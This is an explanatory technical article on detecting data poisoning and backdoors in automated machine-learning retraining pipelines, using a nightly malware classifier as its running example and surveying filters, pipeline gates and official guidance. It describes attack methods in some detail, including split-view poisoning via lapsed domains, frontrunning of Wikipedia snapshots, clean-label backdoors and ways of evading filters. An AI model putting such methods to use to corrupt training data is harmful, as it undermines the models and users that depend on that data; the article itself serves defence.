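# Automated Poisoning Detection in Machine-Learning CI/CD Pipelines

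## What is a machine-learning CI/CD pipeline, and how does poisoned data enter it?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A malware classifier, for example, trains on files labelled malicious or benign, then predicts which label fits a new file. Because new malware appears every day, developers have to retrain the classifier repeatedly, and many automate this with a machine-learning CI/CD pipeline, which builds, tests and releases a model after each change. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. A pipeline that takes in new data on a schedule is exposed to poisoning because anyone who can add records to that data gains some influence over the next release.

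CI/CD comes from ordinary software development. In continuous integration (CI), programmers frequently merge their changes into a shared code base, and automated tests run on every merge. Continuous delivery (CD) automates the packaging and release of whatever passes. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, an engineering guide last reviewed in August 2024, adds continuous training, the automatic retraining of a model when new data arrives or on a schedule. It describes this practice as unique to machine learning. In a machine-learning pipeline, CI also tests data and models, and CD delivers a whole training pipeline, which in turn puts new models into service.

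### One batch, from collection to release

Suppose a security company retrains its malware classifier every night on 10,000 new records, each a file and its label. The files come from customers' machines, platforms where security researchers exchange suspicious programs, and public download sites. Nobody can examine that many files by hand in a day, so the company scans each one with several antivirus engines, uses the majority verdict as the label, and sends disputed files to contractors. Google Cloud's list of pipeline steps doesn't include labelling as a separate step, although a wrong label can do as much harm as a bad file.

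Next, the pipeline converts each file into numbers that describe features such as its size and the system functions it calls, then checks the batch. Under Google Cloud's scheme, missing or unexpected fields stop the run so that engineers can investigate. But Google Cloud treats a large change in the statistics of the values as a sign that real-world data has changed and the model needs retraining. This is sensible for data drift, where no attacker caused the change, but an attacker who shifted the statistics on purpose would hasten the training run.

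Training then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make its verdicts match the labels as closely as possible. The pipeline scores the resulting candidate model on examples kept out of training, compares its score with the current model's, and checks separate segments of the data for weak spots. If the candidate does well enough, the pipeline releases it to a small share of customers and then to all of them. The pipeline then monitors the released model and adds customers' complaints about wrong verdicts to the next day's data.

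Nobody edits code in this cycle. Tuesday's model and Wednesday's can come from identical programs and still classify the same file differently. A software team would look for a malicious change during code review, but here there is no code change to review. Testing differs too, because a conventional test feeds a function a known input and passes or fails on the output, whereas a model's score is an estimate. A classifier that judges 97% of all files correctly will usually get between about 960 and 980 right on a random sample of 1,000, depending on which files are in the sample. A fall from 972 to 965 between two releases may therefore be due to chance, and a similar fall caused by a small attack can go unnoticed.

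Automated pipelines also give attackers more attempts. In the manual pipelines that Google Cloud contrasts them with, a team releases a new model perhaps twice a year. The nightly classifier retrains 365 times a year, usually with no one watching.

### Kinds of poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, classifies poisoning mainly by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning makes the model worse across many inputs. For example, an attacker could flood the feed with ordinary programs labelled malicious until the classifier raises so many false alarms that customers switch it off. Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few chosen inputs or one subgroup. For example, the classifier could learn to label one spyware program benign while judging everything else as before.

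In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, such as a pattern or a word. A poisoned malware classifier might label as safe any file that contains a certain string of bytes, and the attacker could then add that string to any later malware. A backdoor is more useful to the attacker than a single targeted error because the attacker does not have to decide in advance which file to protect.

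Clean-label poisoning uses records whose labels look correct to a reviewer. The attacker submits harmless programs containing the byte string, the antivirus engines correctly label them benign, and the classifier learns to associate the string with safety. The term describes a method, which can serve any of the aims above. Vassilev and colleagues index it under both availability and integrity attacks. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), the survey by Cinà and colleagues on which they modelled their scheme, lists it among the attacker's capabilities rather than the goals. Vassilev and colleagues use malware classification to show why the method is realistic. Outsiders can submit files to threat-intelligence platforms but can't choose the labels, which come from antivirus signatures or other external tools.

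The poisoning rate measures the size of an attack as the share of training records that the attacker controls. Fifty poisoned files in one night's 10,000 give a rate of 0.5%. If the company trained on a whole year of batches together, 3.65 million records, the same fifty files would make up about 0.0014%, though an attacker who sent fifty every night would keep the rate at 0.5%. The attack success rate measures the effect of an attack as the share of attempts in which the poisoned model behaves as the attacker wants. If 180 of 200 malicious files with the trigger pass as benign, the rate is 90%. This rate should be compared with an unpoisoned classifier's miss rate on the same 200 files, since that classifier would also miss some of them.

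### The ways in

Customers' reports and corrections enter the feed by design. An attacker can open several accounts and use each one to report the same piece of malware as a false alarm. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same risk in industrial plants. Operators often retrain intrusion detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with gradual changes in its signals. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to accept a later, real attack. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and five other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies ask that user feedback meet the same security standards as any other training data.

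A labelling contractor who settles disputed cases for the malware company could poison the data without altering any files, by marking one family of malicious programs as benign week after week. Every record would still have a genuine file and an authorised label. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, distinguishes aggrieved insiders, who tend to cause conspicuous damage, from insiders recruited by a state, a rival or a criminal group to plant subtle, long-lived faults. These subtle faults are harder for an automated check to detect.

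Pretrained models bring in poison by another route. Many teams start from a model that someone else has trained and adjust it on their own data, a step known as fine-tuning. Any backdoor in the original then arrives inside the parameters, and no inspection of the nightly 10,000 records can find it. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove it either: Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors that researchers designed to survive the retraining of a model's last few layers on clean data. NSA advises buyers to obtain assurances from the model's developer about the training data, which shifts the question to how far the developer can know. (An attacker might also break into the build system and alter the training code, but that is an intrusion and needs no poisoned data.)

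Scraped web pages and third-party datasets are the best-studied entry points, largely because of *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Earlier research had mostly assumed that an attacker could get data into a training set and studied the effects. Carlini's team found two ways an outsider with little money could get it in.

Split-view poisoning targets datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses of about 400 million images with a caption for each, and users download the images themselves. The content at an address can change after the list is made, so users may download something different from what the publisher saw. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys a lapsed domain can serve any image at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60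 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 images. Even a new list can include lapsed domains. On the day another dataset, COYO-700M, was released, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains costing less than $1,000 in total, because the publisher had spent nearly a year collecting the images.

This attack affects only people who download a dataset after the attacker buys the lapsed domains. To count them, the team bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, answered every request with an error page and logged the traffic. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and leaving the captions unchanged. The model they trained on it gave a chosen image the attacker's label in 60% of attempts. In a second experiment,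 they tried to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as explicit and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Publishers can block this route by storing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes in any way, with each address. Users can then discard any file that doesn't match its hash. This also discards harmless files, since even resizing an image changes its hash. Of 3.3 million images that one dataset listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

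Frontrunning poisoning works on datasets that are copies of a changing source. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but datasets draw on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a malicious edit made just before the copying stays in the snapshot after editors have removed it from the live page. The attacker has to know when the copying process will reach a given article. English Wikipedia starts its snapshots on known days and goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could estimate the moment as

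*t̂ᵢ = t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)*

where *t₀* is the start of the new snapshot, *t₀,prev* the start of the last one, and *tᵢ,prev* the time at which the last one reached article *i*. An article copied nine hours into the previous run will come up about nine hours into the next. Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes, while roughly a third of reversions take more than an hour. Putting the two together, the team estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they examined the median was 8.2% and the highest value 25.3%.

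The 6.5% estimate assumes no other defences, and the paper adds that limits on editing speed and bans on offending addresses would probably keep a real attacker below it. The team made no edits to test it. The NSA repeats the figure as what attackers could achieve, and Hershkovitz presents it as a minimum. Even a tiny fraction of 6.5% would exceed the rate in the team's image experiment, so the exact value matters less than the predictable timetable of the snapshots. Wikipedia could randomise the order of copying, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime.

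Both weaknesses also apply to the malware company. If it fetches programs from a published list of download addresses, it is open to split-view poisoning. If it copies a shared repository at midnight every night, an attacker knows when to upload poisoned files. NSA points out that the remedies above are unavailable for a general web crawl, because there is no trusted first version to hash and no curator to review edits.

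### What has happened outside the laboratory

As of 2026, few real poisoning attacks are publicly documented, and some of the accounts are second-hand. Vassilev and colleagues list three cases. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it in less than a day after users had steered it into racist and abusive posts. Microsoft described a coordinated attack but, according to Hershkovitz, never disclosed the technical weakness, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the behaviour came from retraining. At about the same time, spammers tried to corrupt Gmail's spam filter with millions of messages; Vassilev and colleagues do not report how well this worked. The third case is the closest to the running example. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, and the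 VirusTotal service came to misclassify that family. In all three cases, the attackers acted after the first release and relied on later updates, which continuous training provides.

More recent reports are harder to interpret. Hershkovitz describes the Russian-linked Pravda network of news sites, which has over 1,900 links in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, and concludes that it has poisoned the training data of large chatbots. The evidence is the links and chatbot answers that gave no warning about the material, but a chatbot can also pick up such material by searching the web while it composes an answer, with no effect on its training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that exists to feed falsehoods to AI systems. It also reports that misinformation groups once caused DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include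 the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The intent is clear, but the false summary could also have come from a web search, so it doesn't show that a model was altered. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* adds that the large AI companies filter their data heavily, and that specialised systems in hospitals or banks, which have narrower datasets and fewer checks, are more attractive targets.

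Lists of poisoning incidents often include demonstrations by researchers. Of the four "real-world" cases in Hershkovitz's memorandum, one is the work of Carlini's team, who did not poison any public dataset. Another is a 2018 experiment on a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Poisoned records changed the recommended dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93%, but no clinic used the model. The memorandum also mentions several recent attacks on public model repositories, but cites only research papers, surveys and a law-journal article for them. Vassilev and colleagues describe clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers for Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. These are also laboratory results, which show that the attack works on such classifiers but not whether anyone has used it.

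The short list of known attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a poisoned model can behave normally in almost every respect and a company that discovers one has little reason to announce it. There have been few deliberate searches. In one, Carlini and colleagues checked two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one suspicious domain in the smaller dataset, which its new owner was using to show advertisements, and none in LAION-400M.

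## Where do poisoning checks go in the pipeline?

A gate is an automated check that decides whether data or a model may go on to the next step. The malware company can place gates at five points in its nightly cycle: when files arrive, before training, after training, before release, and during a limited release to a few customers. Each gate can pass the data or model, block it, or quarantine it, which means holding it for review without using or deleting it.

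The company needs several gates because each one misses some problems. Checking the nightly records cannot reveal a backdoor in a pretrained model, and testing the finished model cannot show which of the 10,000 records caused a fault. Early gates also save training time, since the company can reject a bad delivery before training on it. For a rough estimate of the time involved, suppose one training run takes two hours and the company's reviewers can examine about 100 files a day.

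### Gates before training

The arrival gate runs whenever a source delivers files, perhaps hundreds of times a day. It checks the delivery's provenance (its origin and later handling), any hashes or signatures the source supplies, and the fields of each record. It needs no model and takes seconds. The gate blocks any delivery that has an unknown source or a wrong hash. It quarantines a delivery that is valid but unusual, such as one with forty times the normal number of false-alarm reports from one account.

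Existing tools cover much of this work. TensorFlow Extended (TFX), Google's open-source pipeline toolkit, compares statistics of the new data with a schema that defines the properties the data should have. TensorFlow's *The ExampleValidator TFX Pipeline Component* lists four kinds of check: conformity to the schema, differences between training data and the data the model receives in use, drift across batches, and custom rules written in SQL. TFX can also generate the first schema from existing training data. TensorFlow's documentation describes this schema as best-effort, and users are expected to review it. The review is essential for security because a schema inferred from poisoned data will allow the poisoned values.

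Engineers using Great Expectations, another open-source tool, write "expectations", which Kedro, a compatible pipeline framework, defines as falsifiable statements about data. The malware company might require that every label is either "malicious" or "benign" and that every record includes its source. The tool can then act on the results, for example by sending a message to a chat channel. Great Expectations' *Create a Checkpoint with Actions* explains that if nobody has configured an action, the tool just saves the results. The guide's sample actions send a message and update a report, and neither would stop a pipeline. Unless the team connects the result to the next job, training can start despite a warning in the chat channel.

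These tools look for mistakes, and their statistics are too coarse to reveal a small attack. For a feature with distinct categories, such as file type, TFX measures drift between consecutive batches by the L-infinity distance, the largest change in any one category's share:

*d = maxᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|*

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares of category *i* on two successive nights. Fifty poisoned files among 10,000 can change a share by at most 0.5 percentage points. But the share of a category that makes up 20% of files varies between two nights by about 0.57 points (one standard deviation) through chance alone. An alarm set at 0.5 points would go off on more than a third of ordinary nights for this category, and a real pipeline monitors many categories. An attacker can also raise a share gradually, since the comparison goes back only one night.

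When the statistics change, the official advice conflicts. Google Cloud treats a large shift as a reason to retrain. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* treats one as a possible early warning of tampering. NSA suggests that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This is a weak rule for malware, because NSA's own examples of drift include a new type of malware that an antivirus model has not seen, and new malware can spread in a day. A patient attacker can also work slowly. It is safer to quarantine the batch until a person has looked at it, although this keeps yesterday's model in service for another night.

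Data-quality checks have a more basic limit, which is that a poisoned record can pass them. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps*, divide data quality into accuracy, completeness, consistency and timeliness. A clean-label poisoned record can meet all four standards, because the file is genuine and recent, its fields are valid and its label is correct. The paper counts adversarial changes, along with noise and imbalance, among the things that lower data quality. Bayram and Ahmed (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, likewise define robustness as steady performance on data that may be noisy or adversarial. But an attacker, unlike noise, can learn a filter's rules and send records that satisfy them. Engineers can write a quality check from a description of correct data, but to catch an attacker they also need some measure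 of how a record would affect the model.

Record filters attempt this second task. They start once a night, after the last delivery, and score each record for signs of poison. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library of attacks and defences, supplies four, all of which take a classifier as input as well as the data, according to ART's *art.defences.detector.poison*. Two of them, activation clustering and spectral signatures, analyse the internal activity of a neural network, so neither works for a classifier built from decision trees. To use either, the company must train a trial model on the suspect data, run the filter, and then train again on what remains, which doubles the nightly training time to four hours.

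The other two filters work with any type of classifier but need repeated training. Reject on Negative Impact measures how a suspect record changes accuracy on trusted data. If each of the 10,000 records in a night's batch required a full training run, the batch would take 20,000 hours. ART's provenance filter tests whole sources instead, so each record must be labeled with its source. With forty sources, the company would need about forty extra runs, or four hours on twenty machines.

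Settings matter as much as the choice of filter. The published spectral-signature method removes the highest-scoring records, 1.5 times as many as are expected to be poisoned. ART sets the expected share of poisoned data to 33% by default, so the filter would flag 49.5% of the records, or 4,950 files a night. If the company set the share to 0.5%, the filter would flag 75 files, which its reviewers could examine. But nobody knows the true rate in advance, and if an attacker sent 200 files, at least 125 would get through. For activation clustering, ART's documentation refers users to a separate paper on the method's limitations.

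The filter should normally quarantine records and let training continue without them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag about 100 clean files a night, enough to occupy the reviewers fully. These errors would probably include many files from new malware families, which look unusual because they are new. If the company deleted everything unusual, it would lose the records that make nightly retraining worthwhile. Taken literally, the NSA's advice that suspicious data "should not be stored" conflicts with quarantine. A reasonable compromise is to hold such files where no training job can read them.

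### Gates after training

The evaluation gate starts when training ends. It reads the candidate model, the current model and a clean held-out dataset of trusted, labelled examples that the company never uses for training. Scoring takes minutes, and most of the expense is in obtaining trustworthy labels. If the candidate scores worse than the current model by more than the permitted margin, the gate blocks it and the current model stays in service.

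TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* describes how the Evaluator scores the candidate model and a baseline on the same data, both overall and on slices, which are defined parts of the test set such as one malware family. If the candidate meets the developer's thresholds, the Evaluator marks it as "blessed", meaning approved, and a component called the Pusher releases it. The sample configuration requires at least 50% accuracy and a score no more than 0.0000000001 below that of the last blessed model.

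Those sample settings would work badly in the nightly pipeline. Guessing by coin toss gives 50% accuracy. The comparison with the baseline has a different problem: on a fixed test set, each candidate has to match the best score of any model released so far. Suppose that all the nightly models were equally good and differed only by luck. The *n*th model would then have a 1 in *n* chance of setting a record, and the expected number of releases in a year would be

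*1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/365 ≈ 6.5*

or somewhat more if some scores tied. A looser margin lets quality slide. If each candidate may score half a point below its predecessor, accuracy can fall by five points in ten nights without one failed test. The company can limit the slide by also comparing each candidate with an anchor model, an older trusted model that it keeps unchanged.

The test data can also be poisoned. The Evaluator reads an evaluation split of the pipeline's own examples, so if these come from the nightly feed, the split can include the attacker's records. If a corrupt contractor has labeled a spyware program benign, a classifier that calls it benign is scored as correct. AWS recommends using consistent test datasets to compare versions and searching for new weaknesses in specific areas. To protect against poisoning, the test data must also come from somewhere the nightly feed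 cannot reach. The first model needs extra scrutiny because TFX ignores the comparison threshold when there is no baseline, and a poisoned first model could become the baseline for the next one.

A candidate that passes evaluation goes on to the model scan, which looks for signs of a backdoor. The scan needs the model and usually a set of clean inputs, and can take from minutes to hours. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) includes Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small change that would push many inputs into the same class, using 1,000 search steps by default (*art.defences.transformer.poisoning*). A suspicious result is a reason to quarantine the model and have someone examine it, since a clean model can also be vulnerable to such a change.

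Limited release starts after the candidate passes the scan. The pipeline might send it to 1% of customers for twelve hours and monitor its verdicts, customers' complaints, and the files on which it and the current model disagree. AWS recommends alerts when a model's outputs depart from expected patterns. If they do, the pipeline restores the current model. This gate delays the full release by half a day and exposes some customers to a possibly bad model. A trial of more than a day would overlap with the next night's candidate. Monitoring can reveal a surge of false alarms within hours, but customers don't complain about missed malware until someone notices the damage. Monitoring also can't detect an attack if the attacker doesn't use the trigger until the full release.

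### The gates as a configuration file

A CI service reads a configuration file that lists each job, the commands it runs, and the jobs that must succeed before it. The sketch below defines the five gates as jobs in such a file. Its syntax is simplified, and each command stands for a script the company would write.

```yaml
triggers:
  delivery: check-arrival        # whenever a source sends files
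  nightly: freeze-batch          # 00:30

jobs:
  check-arrival:
    run: verify_source && check_schema
    on_failure: block_delivery
    on_warning: quarantine_delivery

  freeze-batch:
    run: save_version approved/ --as tonight

  filter-records:
    needs: freeze-batch
    run: score_records tonight --review-limit 100
    on_warning: quarantine_records
    on_failure: hold_batch       # more than 100 records flagged

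  train:
    needs: filter-records
    run: train tonight --output candidate

  evaluate:
    needs: train
    run: compare candidate current anchor --data clean_heldout --by-slice
    on_failure: block_release

  scan-model:
    needs: evaluate
    run: search_for_trigger candidate
    on_warning: quarantine_model

  limited-release:
    needs: scan-model
    run: release candidate --customers 1% --hours 12
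    on_failure: restore_current
```

The *needs* lines enforce the order, so if a job fails, the jobs that depend on it do not start. Training proceeds if only a few records are quarantined, but if the filter flags more than 100, the whole batch waits for a person to review it. Anyone who floods the feed with suspicious files can therefore delay the next update, so the company also has to decide how long it will keep an old model in service.

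The *freeze-batch* job saves an exact copy of the night's data. Versioning lets the company find every model that trained on a bad source's records, though it does not detect poison. AWS suggests using its Feature Store to version training data and the MLflow model registry to record each model's version and scores. Both also help a team return to an earlier release.

Published examples of security checks in CI often omit poisoning. *Automating machine learning security checks using CI/CD* (Gul, 2025) gives configuration files for the CI service CircleCI with three jobs, which search the code for exposed passwords and keys, check software packages for known vulnerabilities, and compare the trained model's hash with a stored one. Gul lists data poisoning first among the threats, but none of the jobs examines the training data for it. The two hashes also always match, because the job runs the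 training script immediately before comparing them, and the script writes a new reference hash every time it runs. To be useful, the reference would have to be stored where the training script cannot change it. Even then, the comparison would only show whether the same code and data reproduce the same model. The nightly classifier gets new data every day, so its hash should change.

### What can run on every batch

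The checks differ widely in how often a team can run them. Source and schema checks are light enough to run on every delivery. Record filters and evaluation fit into a nightly cycle if the company pays for the extra training. A thorough model scan may not finish overnight. In that case, the company could run a short scan on each candidate and a full one every week, but up to six releases might go out between full scans with only the short scan.

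Large language models need a different schedule for checks because training one from scratch can take months, so the developer cannot retrain the model to test each change in the data. The natural units to check are shards, the separate files that make up the training data, and checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

| Check | Nightly malware classifier | Large language model |
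|---|---|---|
| Source and schema | Every delivery | Every shard, before training reads it |
| Record filters | Once a night | Every shard, with cheap methods or a small trial model |
| Clean held-out test | Every candidate | A short test at each checkpoint and a full test at the end |
| Backdoor scan | Every candidate, or a full scan weekly | The finished model, and again after later fine-tuning |
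| Limited release | Every release | Every release |

Comparing checkpoints can narrow the search for bad data. Suppose a developer has 2,000 shards and saves a checkpoint after every fifty. If checkpoint 20 behaves normally and checkpoint 21 does not, the fifty shards between them are the first place to look. This is only a guide, because poison in earlier shards may have taken time to have a visible effect, and many developers shuffle their data so that one source's records end up in every shard. Each record therefore needs a label giving its source. A developer who finds the fault only at the end of the run and goes back to checkpoint 20 has to repeat half of the training.

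Some checks don't work within a single shard. For data from general web crawls, NSA recommends consensus, such as accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. Counting those websites requires a comparison across the whole collection. An attacker can still publish the same falsehood on many sites, though at greater expense. NSA concedes that prescribing precise methods for filtering the training data of such large models is currently impractical, and calls the work a "best-effort endeavor".

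After the first training run, developers often fine-tune a language model on much smaller datasets, including users' ratings of its answers. This is closer to the malware company's cycle, and developers can run record filters and a clean test each time they fine-tune.

### Official guidance and legal duties

NSA and its partners recommended in May 2025 guidance that data be verified and validated each time new data or user feedback enters the model, which for the malware company means every night. They also recommend running anomaly detection before training, and sanitising data, for example by filtering and sampling, before any process that adjusts a model's parameters. If the database of training data fails its certificate check when a run begins, they advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database. The guidance is advice for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors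 and operators of critical infrastructure. It specifies no error rates or test sizes, so a company could follow it with very weak gates.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and attacks on pretrained components (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must also state their system's accuracy in its instructions for use and keep its performance consistent throughout its lifecycle. The article does not prescribe particular checks, but a provider that retrains every night could reasonably use the stated accuracy as the minimum score at the evaluation gate.

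Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), an analysis of the article, describes such feedback loops as a source of distribution shift, in which the data a model receives no longer resembles its training data. Such a loop would form if the malware company counted its own classifier among the antivirus engines that vote on labels. A file that a poisoned model wrongly marked as safe on Monday could then enter Tuesday's training data with the wrong label. Excluding the company's classifier from the vote would break the loop.

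These duties do not apply yet. Under the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, in force since 27 July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some uses in critical infrastructure. For AI systems covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. A high-risk system on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The provision does not specify whether nightly retraining with unchanged code counts as a change of design.

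The malware classifier may fall outside Article 15. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu), part of the Act's preamble, says that components meant solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. But Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports on an earlier Commission document that would class AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices as high-risk. The 2026 amendments have since narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Under that wording, a malware classifier for office computers is probably exempt, but one that protects a device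 whose failure could injure someone is less clearly exempt.

Even a high-risk classifier might not need a separate cybersecurity assessment. According to the European Commission's *Recital 77* page, a system that meets the essential requirements of the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products should also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The provider would still have to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

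## Can poisoned records be found before training?

Filters can find some poisoned records before training. A filter may catch a poisoned record that has an impossible value, a label that disagrees with similar records, or an unusual effect inside a trained model. In published tests, filters have done well against simple attacks but badly against attackers who knew how the filters worked. Filters also flag clean records, which is a serious problem in a nightly pipeline because nearly all of its records are clean.

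### Filters that compare records

Range checks, like the schema checks at the arrival gate, reject impossible values such as a negative file size. Distribution checks compare a whole batch with trusted reference data. One version divides each word's count in the new data by its count in the reference data, then flags records containing words with a high ratio. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Phantom Transfer* on text that an earlier attack had marked with the made-up word "BadMagick". It flagged every poisoned record and no clean ones. The malware company could count byte strings in the same way. A string that appears in fifty of tonight's benign files and none of last month's would stand out. An attacker could avoid this check by using a combination of features that are each common in ordinary programs.

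Outlier filters treat each record as a point whose coordinates are its feature values. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe five of them. The most basic finds the average of each class and scores each record by its distance from that average:

*s = ‖x − μ‖*

where *x* is the record and *μ* is the average of all records with the same label. The defender removes the highest-scoring records, which in their experiments meant 5% of each class. Another filter measures distance only along the line between the two class averages, since that direction matters most for telling the classes apart. A third measures the distance to a record's fifth-nearest neighbour and removes isolated records. The remaining two remove records that a trained model fits badly and records that lie far outside the few directions in which most of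 the data vary.

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes a nearest-neighbour check for wrong labels. The check finds the *k* records most similar to each record, and if the share with the most common label reaches a threshold, it gives the record that label. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 100 records from each of three public datasets and flipped 20% of the labels, choosing flips that did the most damage. The flips multiplied the error rate by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5. With the check, the error rate stayed close to its original level on two datasets and was slightly higher on the third. The method needed a small trusted dataset to choose *k*, and it slightly raised the error rate when there was no attack.

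The threshold in that experiment was 0.5. With two classes, the most common label always has at least half the neighbours, so the algorithm gave every record the majority label among its neighbours. An anti-malware company that did this would relabel a new malicious program as benign whenever it resembled ordinary software. Sending records whose labels differ from that majority to reviewers would be safer.

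The label check works best against scattered errors. People find these hard to spot because, as the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out, flipping a label leaves no strange-looking marks on the data. The check works poorly against a contractor who marks a whole malware family as benign, because each file's nearest neighbours then come from the same family and have the same wrong label. Paudice and colleagues left such coordinated attacks to future work. Clean-label poison also passes the check, since its labels are correct. For some clean-label attacks, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a variant called deep k-NN, which looks for neighbours among a neural network's internal representations of the records.

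### Filters that need a trained model

Activation clustering also uses these internal representations, called activations, which are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a network can give two records the same label for different reasons. A backdoored network classifies an ordinary program as benign because of the program's features, but it classifies malware with a trigger as benign because of the trigger, so the two should produce different activations.

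The defender first trains a network on the suspect data and saves the activations of its last hidden layer for every record. After sorting the records by label and compressing the activations into fewer dimensions, the defender uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide each class in two. K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether the division means anything. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

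- Compare the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes tended to divide into roughly equal halves, so a very small cluster is suspicious.
- Calculate the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. If no clean data are available for comparison, they suggest treating a class as suspicious above a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15.
- Retrain without one cluster and let the new model classify it. If most of the cluster's records come out as another class, they are probably poisoned.

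In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, k-means separated poisoned from clean records more than 99% of the time. A later paper, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), reports that silhouette scores for clean sets and sets containing triggers overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher. That study used triggers found in normally trained models, so planted triggers may be easier to detect. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* says that with a subtle trigger, such as a single changed pixel, the representations of clean and poisoned records may be too close to separate.

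Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same kind of data but give each record a score:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, collect the records' internal representations and subtract the class average from each.
3. Find the direction in which these centred representations vary most.
4. Score each record by its squared projection on that direction.
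5. Remove the highest-scoring records and retrain from scratch.

The score of record *i* is

*τᵢ = ((Rᵢ − R̄) · v)²*

where *Rᵢ* is its representation, *R̄* the class average and *v* the direction of greatest variation. If the poisoned records form a group far from the clean ones, the gap between the groups creates much of the variation, and *v* points roughly along it.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 5,000 small training images in each of ten classes. In most runs, the method removed all or nearly all of the poison. In one of the worst runs, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean model. The method also worked when the team merged cats and dogs into one class to make it more varied. A malware feed is a harder case because it has hundreds of program types under two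 labels.

The team also proved that the method can separate the two groups if

*‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε*

where *μ₁* and *μ₂* are the average clean and poisoned representations, *σ²* is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction, and *ε* is the poison's share of the class. With 5% poison, the averages must be about 11*σ* apart. With 1%, or fifty files among 5,000 labelled benign, they must be about 24*σ* apart. The method may work with smaller gaps, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary and the team made no effort to find the best constant. Still, the guarantee is weakest for small attacks, and small attacks can be enough. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack configuration it tested on models of program code had a 100% success rate, even with 1% poison.

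An attack can also avoid creating the gap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images with no visible trigger and correct-looking labels. The test favoured the defender, who knew which class was poisoned. That class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the threshold was loose enough to flag 135. The filter found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half in its best result.

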